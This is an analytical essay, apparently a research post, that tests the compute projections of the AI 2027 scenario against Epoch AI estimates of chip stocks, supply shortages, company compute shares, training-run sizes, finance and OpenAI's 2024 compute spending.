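These are counts of chips delivered, which may not yet be running. Epoch AI bases its guess about the delay between delivery and use on CoreWeave, a cloud company that reported taking about three months to install chips in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Nvidia may also record a sale before the chips reach a cloud company, for instance when it sells to a server maker. The delay accounts for the gap between the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and the 12–16 million running.

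In the newest count, the stock of chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data. About 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025, so the total was about 31 million by mid-2026. If the computing power of quarterly sales keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds it has since 2024, the total will be about 49 million at the end of 2026.

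| Million H100e | Dean's forecast | Sold | Running, 3-month delay | Running, 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Mid-2026 | 27 (interpolated) | 31 | 25 | 20 |
| End of 2026, if sales stay on trend | 40 | 49 | 39 | 31 |

Dean adds each year's production to the stock without an installation delay, so his figures are more comparable to chips sold than to chips installed, and they were slightly too low by that measure. If they are meant to represent usable compute, they were about right assuming a three-month installation delay and too high assuming a six-month one. All of these differences are within the uncertainty of Epoch AI's sales estimates.

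The two estimates of the stock for 2025 match closely because two differences partly cancel. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100e, compared with Dean's 11 million. But Dean started with 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply only about 6.7 million. Both put 2024 sales at roughly 5 million, so the gap in the starting stock comes from older chips. Epoch AI counts only some of those, because its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else. Dean therefore underestimated 2025 production by nearly a fifth, which matters more for later years than the disagreement about older chips.

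The number of chips is also easy to confuse with their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million physical chips by late 2025, with a total computing power of about 20 million H100e. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, starts from 20 million chips in data centres and doubles that every nine months to reach 200 million by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which rises partly because each chip is faster, so the number of chips grows more slowly.

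Sales in 2027 would have to be about 1.8 times those of 2026, well below the current trend, for the stock of chips sold to reach Dean's 100 million by the end of that year. For 100 million to be running by then, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use, sales would have to keep growing about 2.5-fold a year. Growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. Google's supply has not slowed. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

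### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

Packaging and memory became scarce first, as Dean expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, when the four large American designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then eased the shortage by expanding, and memory became the main constraint during 2025. By the second half of that year, the four companies were using almost the entire world supply of HBM. Part of the increase in their use was a one-off, because American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers at the end of 2024. In May 2026, all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch AI reported that the shortage would probably last through 2027.

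The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to expand partly because each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200. HBM also uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), and the ratio is approaching four with the next generation. Memory makers used to accept this because HBM was more profitable. In 2026, the shortage raised the price of ordinary memory so much that it earned similar or better margins. Chiam, Xie and Wang expect that AI companies will have to pay more for HBM if they want suppliers to shift capacity towards it.

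Dean's forecast has gone wrong on wafers, which he thought were "very unlikely" to hold back production before 2028. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, wrote in March 2026 that TSMC's N3 wafers were already among the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. They estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and that TSMC can't meet demand for two years because it must first build more cleanroom space. These figures come from the firm's own models, which outsiders can't check, but Epoch AI also expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck.

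Dean's mistake was to treat N5 and N3 as one pool. AI's share of that pool was still low in 2025, but nearly every major designer then moved its new chips to N3 at about the same time. Dean knew that Rubin would use N3 and counted on the move for most of the gain in efficiency. His two growth factors therefore depend on each other, which multiplying them hides. N3 provides more performance per unit of chip area, but less N3 capacity is available. A designer who can't get N3 wafers can keep making chips on the older process, as Nvidia is doing with Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expect to outsell Rubin in 2026. Production then grows, but average efficiency improves more slowly.

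AI companies can still take some wafers from phone makers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips, provided the memory is also available. That is about 3.5 million H100e, or 14% of the production Dean forecast for the year. Raising AI's share of N3 from 60% to 86% allows 1.4-fold growth in 2027, in addition to any growth from new TSMC capacity. After that, taking every remaining wafer would add only another 16%. Dean described the same slowdown, but here it starts from a smaller pool of wafers and perhaps a year earlier.

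None of this has clearly slowed sales growth yet. Supply can grow quickly during a shortage, as it did in the first half of 2026, and still fall short of what buyers want at current prices. Chiam and colleagues attribute the shortage largely to demand that rose faster than TSMC had planned for.

The extra memory matters most for inference, which H100e measures poorly. In the Russian report, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for running AI agents, as measured by an Epoch AI index that takes memory into account. The index is theoretical, and in one test a GB300 system achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

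### A forecast to 2031

Dean's table ends in 2027. *Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario about Europe's position in AI, extends the method and measures AI compute by the electrical power it needs. It projects an increase from about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. In the scenario, growth slows from 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold in 2031, mainly because of a shortage of lithography machines. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, had earlier estimated 435 GW by 2030.

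*Europe 2031* uses 1.25 as the yearly growth factor for the total electrical power of all chips in use, whereas Dean's 1.25 refers to the chip area produced in a year. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 1.4 times as energy-efficient every year. If that continues, 1.25-fold growth in electrical power means about 1.75-fold growth in computing power. Dean also started from 15 GW at the end of 2025, half the figure in *Europe 2031*, although his count of H100e was nearly right. He assumed 750 watts per H100e, but Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, 1.9 GW for 1.7 million H100e, come to about 1,100 watts each.

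*Europe 2031* then checks its total against the world's supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on logic and memory chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The check uses an estimate by Patel, the chief executive of SemiAnalysis, that producing 1 GW of Rubin-class chips a year occupies about 3.5 EUV machines, according to Kandek's (2026) notes on an interview with him. About 300 machines are in use, and ASML ships 70 a year, which may rise to a little over 100 by 2030. These figures are roughly consistent with the 700 machines that *Europe 2031* assumes for 2031.

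One can reproduce the check approximately. If the number of machines grows evenly from 300 in 2026 to 700 in 2031, they provide 3,000 machine-years of work over the six years:

3,000 machine-years / 3.5 per GW ≈ 860 GW

*Europe 2031* estimates that the world's EUV capacity could produce 780–870 GW of chips. It assumes that half of this capacity goes to AI chips, or 390–430 GW, which is enough for its forecast of about 370 GW. Since 30 GW already existed, AI would need about 340 GW of new chips, or about 40–44% of the world's EUV capacity, plus whatever it takes to replace chips that wear out.

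This tests whether the forecast is physically possible, but gives no reason to prefer 370 GW to, say, 250 GW. Packaging or memory could keep output well below what the lithography machines allow. The forecast also doesn't independently confirm Dean's, because its slowdown comes from forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project and the lithography figures come from the head of the firm that published the N3 estimates.

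### Which errors matter over two years and over five

In a two-year forecast, the main risk is a wrong figure for current production. Each later year's production is calculated as a multiple of that figure, so if output is 20% higher than a forecaster thinks and the growth rate is right, all later additions to the stock will also be 20% higher. The gap between chips sold and chips running matters about as much, because at recent growth rates a three-month delay lowers the usable stock by about a fifth. An error in the old stock soon becomes insignificant. If the world had 2 million H100e at the end of 2023 instead of Dean's 4 million, his total for the end of 2027 would be only 2% too high.

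Small errors in the growth rate are tolerable over two years but become serious over five because they compound. If growth is 2.5-fold a year instead of 2.25-fold, the result is 1.2 times as large after two years and 1.7 times as large after five. Similarly, if chip efficiency improved 1.25-fold a year instead of 1.35-fold, output would be 14% lower after two years and about a third lower after five.

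Projected supply over five years depends most on when growth in chip production slows. The table extends Dean's figures with efficiency growing 1.35-fold a year, and varies only the year in which growth in chip production falls from his baseline to 1.25-fold a year.

| Production growth slows | Stock at end of 2027 | Stock at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2027 | 82 million H100e | 480 million H100e |
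| From 2028, as Dean expects | 100 million H100e | 660 million H100e |
| Not before 2031 | 100 million H100e | 1,190 million H100e |

If the slowdown came a year earlier than Dean expects, which the N3 shortage makes plausible, the stock would be about three months behind his forecast at the end of 2027 and about seven months behind at the end of 2030. The gap between Dean's forecast and one with no slowdown is larger, as his path would take just over a year longer to reach 1,190 million.

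All three paths also depend on the factories continuing to run. One company makes nearly all leading AI chips, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. A long interruption there would stop most additions to the stock of chips.

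## How long can training runs outgrow the chip supply?

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Runs can outgrow the supply for a time because each one uses only a small part of it:

training compute = world's chips × company's share × fraction of its chips in the run × speed per chip × length of the run

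Counting chips in H100 equivalents (H100e) keeps the speed per chip roughly constant. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold, the product of three factors must double every year: the company's share of the world's chips, the fraction of its chips used in the run, and the length of the run. It would double if the company's share and the run length each grew about 1.4-fold a year. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year, and if the company's share also stopped rising, growth would fall to 2.5-fold.

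### A company's share of the world's chips

In AI 2027, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and the world's grows 2.25-fold, so the company's share rises 1.5-fold a year. The time a share takes to rise from s₀ to s₁ is

t = ln(s₁/s₀) / ln(company's growth / world's growth)

Dean puts the company's share of the chip supply at about 15% in early 2027. If that share grows 1.5-fold a year, it will reach 50% in three years (ln(3.33) / ln(1.5)), in early 2030. After that, the share could double at most once more, and then the company's compute could grow only as fast as the supply. Dean also gives the yearly rise in share as 1.4-fold elsewhere, and at that rate the company would reach 50% about seven months later.

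Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) makes the same calculation possible for real companies, with estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The table divides each estimate by the number of H100e running at the time, which was 16 million or 12 million depending on how long installation takes.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
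|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% | 51% |

OpenAI's figure is one of the better ones because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025.

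OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share rose 1.33-fold. The date at which it would reach half of the world's compute depends heavily on which growth rates continue:

| Yearly growth, OpenAI and world | Rise in share | 50% reached, starting from 11% | 50% reached, starting from 14.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× and 3×, as in 2025 | 1.33× | Spring 2031 | Spring 2030 |
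| 3.4× and 2.25×, as in AI 2027 | 1.5× | Autumn 2029 | End of 2028 |
| 4× and 2.5×, the recent growth in chip sales | 1.6× | Spring 2029 | Summer 2028 |

These dates don't account for OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI would probably reach 50% later than the table suggests, if at all. If all five developers' compute grew 1.33 times as fast as the world's, they would be using every AI chip sometime between spring 2028 and spring 2029. OpenAI has 28% of the five developers' compute, so its share of the world's compute would stop at 28%, and it could reach 50% only by taking compute from the others. Epoch AI's own illustration covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined share starts at 20%, doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five, but Epoch AI adds that they would run out of room to grow sooner if more developers kept pace.

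In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this could let one or two companies go well above 28%. But they are expensive, because long-term contracts cover much of the world's cloud capacity and GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026.

Dean's forecast that the leading company would have 20% of AI compute in 2027 looks good so far. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, which Epoch AI takes to mean perhaps 12 GW. If chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient every year, 12 GW would power about 21 million H100e, or roughly a fifth of the 100 million that could be running by then.

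### How long a run can last

Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that lengthening them will stop being worthwhile once they last about 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The reason is that a developer who wants the best possible model on a given date has to choose when to start. An earlier start gives the run more time, but commits it to older chips and older methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so starting a year earlier costs a factor of 3 × 1.35, or 4.05. A run of d years then produces effective compute in proportion to

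d / 4.05ᵈ

which is largest when d = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithmic efficiency improved only twofold a year, the best length would be about a year. If it improved sixfold, it would be less than six months.

If runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, the largest will reach this length in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is soft because effective compute changes little near its maximum. By the formula, a twelve-month run has 6% less effective compute than an 8.6-month run, and an eighteen-month run has 30% less. Developers can therefore train for somewhat longer than nine months and use more FLOP, but they would not get a better model.

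Growing budgets could make the best run length much shorter. If a run could use only the chips its developer had at the start, and spending grew 3.5-fold a year, the same formula would give about four and a half months. Epoch AI leaves this effect out because engineers can add new chips during a run. They can also apply new methods to a model after pre-training, which makes starting early less of a disadvantage.

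### Fitting a run into a data centre

A company's chips are spread over many sites, but the chips in one training run have to exchange data constantly. The size of the largest site therefore limits a run unless the developer can connect several sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. When it varied the data to reflect errors in its estimates, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading systems of earlier years grew more slowly, doubling in computing power every nine months.

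In November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100e. At 30% utilisation, it would perform 7.5×10²⁷ FLOP in 8.6 months. A run that started when the site reached this size in July 2026 would finish in March 2027, almost exactly on the fivefold trend from Grok 4. But SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so no single run is likely to use all of it.

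Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It then expects QTS Cedar Rapids to have 3.5 million H100e in November and Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million in January 2028. These would bring the record for a single site back to its trend, which is slower than the trend for training compute. A run that used all of Hyperion from January 2028 would reach 2.5×10²⁸ FLOP by September, when the fivefold trend would be at 8.5×10²⁸. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout could narrow that gap by up to a factor of two.

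To stay on the trend after early 2027, developers will probably have to train across several sites. Epoch AI says this is uncommon and has been demonstrated only below frontier scale. Reinforcement learning may make it easier, because chips that generate attempts exchange much less data than chips that update the model.

### Lead times

Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI used this to argue that growth in compute would soon slow down:

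| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

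Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. When Epoch AI made its forecast, OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

A delay of five years makes sense if investors wait for the results of each expansion before they pay for the next, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. A 2.2-fold expansion is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about four months to the lead time. Five expansions in a row would add delays of roughly 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in total. If companies instead begin each expansion before seeing the results of the last, only the final delay of 20 months counts, and the cluster arrives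 around 2032.

Investors have not waited so far. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Construction has also been fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. The argument is stronger for chip factories, because more money would do little to end the shortage of N3 wafers sooner.

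### Power and finance

The shortage of electricity is more local than national. Dean projects that the leading company will need about 10 GW in December 2027, and all AI data centres in the United States about 50 GW, or 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Developers lack sites with a large grid connection and the permits to use it. For one expansion, Anthropic's partner Fluidstack arranged to lease 1.43 GW at five sites from several developers, which was faster than waiting for one company to prepare them all. This gets Anthropic the power it needs, but spreading the chips across sites makes them harder to use for a single run.

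The companies that own most of the chips now find it harder to pay for them. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23%, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI data. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. FactSet (2026) expected the five companies to spend more than $690 billion in fiscal 2026 and said they were turning to borrowing, share sales and leasing. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares.

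Growth in chip supply depends on this spending. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, supply grows 2.5-fold a year, which is the rate Epoch AI observes. If spending could grow only as fast as cash flow, supply would grow 1.8-fold a year.

Outside lenders have so far filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of it pays for Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the covered debt carries 5.75% interest. Lenders were also willing to provide $4.5 billion without Broadcom's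 protection, but at 8.5%.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. Revenue growth supports this view. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion. But one well-financed expansion is little evidence of how lenders would behave after a bad year, and the guarantees against customers failing tie Broadcom and Google to those same customers.

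Finance becomes a much tighter limit once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the whole industry's compute would have to grow just as fast, and its spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's gross world product. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

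### The training runs in AI 2027

Dean's table of training runs combines a projection of the company's compute with an assumption about how much of it goes into training:

| Model | Training period | Company's compute (million H100e) | Fraction used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 0.6 | 40% | 1×10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 1.6 | 40% | 4×10²⁷ |
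| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 5.3 | 36% | 2×10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 9.6 | 24% | 1×10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 14.4 | 20% | 1×10²⁸ more |

Agent-3 and Agent-4 are made by further training the large model from 2026, so their training compute adds to Agent-2's. The total only doubles between March and December 2027 because, in the scenario, the company uses most of its new chips for research.

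From Agent-0 to Agent-2, training compute seems to grow fivefold a year, faster than the company's total compute. Part of the difference is due to rounding, since Dean's inputs give about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP for Agent-0 and 1.8×10²⁸ for Agent-2, which is closer to fourfold growth a year. Most of the remaining difference comes from the training runs lengthening from eight months to twelve.

The company's compute is the part of Dean's forecast that outsiders can check, and the forecast has been fairly accurate there. Dean forecast 1.6 million H100e for the end of 2025, when OpenAI had about 1.7 million. For October 2026, Dean forecast 5.3 million, and OpenAI had about 4.9 million if its compute kept growing fourfold a year.

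The runs look too large, or at least too early. Agent-0 has twice the estimated compute of Grok 4 and finishes two months before Grok 4's release, which puts it about seven months ahead of the fivefold trend. Agent-2 is also about seven months ahead. Agent-1 would have needed 650,000 H100e when the largest single site had fewer than 500,000, although Dean expects companies to try spreading their largest runs over two or three data centres. Informal estimates put the largest models of 2026 at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of Agent-1's compute.

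If those estimates are right, Dean overestimated the share of a company's compute that goes into one run. Dean assumed 36–40% for training. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over 8.6 months needs about 150,000 H100e at 30% utilisation, which is 4% of what OpenAI probably had in mid-2026. Reinforcement learning could raise that share to perhaps 12%, because it uses the chips less efficiently.

### Is 2×10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030?

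In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It examined limits from power, chip production, training data and latency, the minimum time each training step takes regardless of the number of chips. Power was the tightest limit. A single campus might get 1–5 GW by 2030, so the largest runs would probably need several campuses. Chip production would allow about 9×10²⁹ FLOP, and data and latency set higher limits still.

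That conclusion implies slower growth now than it did in 2024. Training compute would have to grow only threefold a year to get from Grok 4 to 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, whereas fivefold growth would lead to about 3×10³⁰. Epoch AI's case for growth until 2030 is therefore compatible with a considerable slowdown.

On the newer figures, 2×10²⁹ FLOP also looks physically possible. Over 8.6 months at 30% utilisation, such a run needs about 29 million H100e. If chip production slows after 2027 as Dean expects, the world would have around 550 million when the run takes place, so it would use about 5% of them. If energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year for four years, OpenAI's 1,100 watts per H100e would fall to just under 300, and the run would need about 8 GW. Epoch AI's projection from past supercomputers is similar: a leading system in 2030 would draw 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions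 of dollars.

Whether anyone will attempt such a run is harder to predict. The next table holds the chip supply, run length and utilisation fixed, and varies only the company's share of the supply and the fraction of its chips used in the run. The fractions of 4% and 17% are what OpenAI would have needed in 2026 for runs of 10²⁷ FLOP and 4×10²⁷ FLOP. The larger run is the one on the fivefold trend.

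| Company's share of the world's chips | Fraction of its chips in the run | Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 3×10²⁸ |
| 20% | 17% | 1.3×10²⁹ |
| 30% | 17% | 1.9×10²⁹ |
| 50% | 40% | 7.5×10²⁹ |

Even the highest of these is only a quarter of what fivefold growth would produce. Raising the company's share from 20% to 50% makes the run 2.5 times as large, while raising the fraction of its chips used for the run from 4% to 40% makes it ten times as large. The size of the largest run in 2030 may therefore depend more on how many chips a company can spare from experiments and customers than on how many it can get.

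## How do AI companies divide their compute today?

In 2024, OpenAI spent about 7% of its compute budget on the final training runs of the models it released and about 26% on serving customers. The remaining two-thirds went to experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research. Companies rarely disclose such figures, so Epoch AI estimated these from press reports about OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of what each run cost.

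### How Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's spending

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. They list the year's compute costs as $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research cost was amortised, or spread in the accounts, over "multiple years", so OpenAI probably paid more than $1 billion for research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

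Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs. Models come out some time after their training, so it counted those that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI thinks it trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

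For the other models, Epoch AI worked out costs from FLOP. It estimated that GPT-4o took between 1×10²⁵ and 5×10²⁵ FLOP, or about $45 million at 30% utilisation. It assumed that the reasoning models, such as o1, added 1–30% to the compute of their base models. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of spending on R&D compute.

Even if these estimates have fairly large errors, final training runs took a minority of R&D compute. If GPT-4.5 was at the top of all three ranges, it cost $1.2 billion, and final runs took about a quarter of R&D compute. If OpenAI's research compute was $1 billion, the share for final runs rises from 10% to 12%.

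The $1.8 billion inference figure is less certain. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, an earlier summary of press reports, gives about $4 billion for inference in 2024 and the same $3 billion for training. That would raise inference from 26% of the total to 44%. Epoch AI considers $1.8 billion plausible because OpenAI's revenue was about $3.7 billion, which implies a margin of about 50% on inference. At $4 billion, OpenAI would have spent more on running its models than it earned from them. This is possible for a company with many free users, but the lower figure is more plausible.

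### Do other developers follow the same pattern?

OpenAI's division of compute in 2024 could have been unusual. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on R&D compute in their share-offering documents. They also publish most of their models, which makes the compute used in their training runs easier to estimate.

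Denain and Wu converted each model's training FLOP into chip-hours, assuming a range of utilisation rates, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched each company's spending with the models it released about three months later.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
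| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The figure for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This share is too low, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's training runs but not the experiments behind them. The figure for Z.ai is probably a little too high, because its disclosed R&D compute leaves out hardware the company owns.

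The share is probably higher at companies that follow the frontier. A leading developer doesn't know which ideas will work at scale, so it has to test many that fail. A follower can learn from papers and rumours which ones worked, or train on the outputs of a leading model (distillation). Just knowing that something is possible saves some of the search. In the extreme case, a rival that needed no experiments or data generation of its own could have reproduced OpenAI's 2024 models for about $500 million instead of $5 billion.

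MiniMax fits this explanation. Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai was also a follower, and final runs made up about the same share of its R&D compute as of OpenAI's. The same would be true of MiniMax if Hailuo 02 cost less than Denain and Wu think. The three companies show that final runs can be a small part of R&D compute at very different budgets, but they are weak evidence of how much followers save.

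These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP would differ. Experiments leave chips idle between runs, after failed jobs and during debugging, while developers keep the chips in a final run as busy as they can. If final runs achieved 30% utilisation and all other R&D only 15%, final runs that received a tenth of the spending would produce 18% of the FLOP.

### The 2024 baseline in AI 2027

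Dean's figures appear to contradict Epoch AI's. He estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs, ten times the 4% it used for experiments. Another 20% went to synthetic data (training data that models generate), 1% to research automation, 33% to serving customers and 2% to monitoring models for misuse and other problems.

Most of the contradiction disappears if one groups Dean's categories to match the ones in the press reports:

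| Category in the reports | Spending, with Epoch AI's adjustment | Share of spending | Dean's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $3 billion | 44% | 40% (training runs) |
| Research | $2 billion | 29% | 25% (synthetic data, experiments, research automation) |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% | 35% (customers, monitoring) |

So 40% is a reasonable estimate of the share that OpenAI counts as training in its accounts. That category presumably includes trial runs, failed runs and unreleased models, whereas Epoch AI's 7% covers only the final runs of released models.

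The training runs that Dean himself describes also add up to much less than 40% of OpenAI's compute. He mentions one pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on an average of 100,000 H100s for two and a half months, which total 650,000 H100-months. He estimates that OpenAI used 250,000 H100s on average, or 3 million H100-months over a year, so these runs account for only about 22% of its compute.

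About 18 of the 33 percentage points between 40% and 7% come from different definitions. The other 15 mostly reflect a real disagreement. Dean's pre-training run is about 1.6 times as large as Epoch AI's middle estimate for GPT-4.5. The two estimates differ far more on reinforcement learning. Dean's figure is about 180 million H100-hours, while Epoch AI's upper assumption for a reasoning model built on GPT-4o is 30% of the base model's compute, or about 6 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation. Some of the reinforcement learning in Dean's estimate may have gone into models that OpenAI released after March 2025, which Epoch AI didn't count.

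His 4% figure for experiments is probably too low. It would be about $270 million of OpenAI's spending, but research compute cost $1 billion or more, according to the reports. Both figures could be right only if most of what OpenAI calls research was data generation.

### What a wrong baseline does to a forecast

The definition matters because Dean also applies the 40% to single models, such as Agent-1 with its eight-month run. GPT-4.5 probably had a much smaller share. OpenAI's 2024 budget would have rented about 370,000 H100s for the whole year at $2.12 an hour, and GPT-4.5 used perhaps 63,000 H100s, or 17% of that number, for four months. Dean's method assumes twice the time and 2.4 times the share of chips, so it gives a run 4.7 times as large from the same fleet. If the compute used for training runs grows fivefold a year, the method predicts each run almost a year too early.

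If the estimated share is too high by the same factor every year, the projected growth rate is still correct and only the dates are wrong. If the error changes over time, the growth rate is wrong too. Dean expects experiments to rise from 4% of the company's compute in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027, while its total compute grows 60-fold, so experiment compute would grow about 525-fold. If experiments already took 20% in 2024, experiment compute would grow only 105-fold to reach the same end point.

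If a company puts less compute into its final training runs than a forecast assumes, it has more left for experiments, which improve algorithmic efficiency. The forecast would then overestimate the size of the next model and underestimate how much research had gone into it. These errors partly offset each other in a forecast of capabilities.

Other forecasts have also drawn on Dean's shares. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects how many large models developers will release. It cites his 40% for 2024 through 2026 when dividing the world's compute between training and other uses, and notes that public estimates vary widely. But the projection should count only the compute that goes into released models, which Epoch AI's much lower figure measures, so using 40% would overestimate the number of large models.

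### Customers and research compete for the same chips

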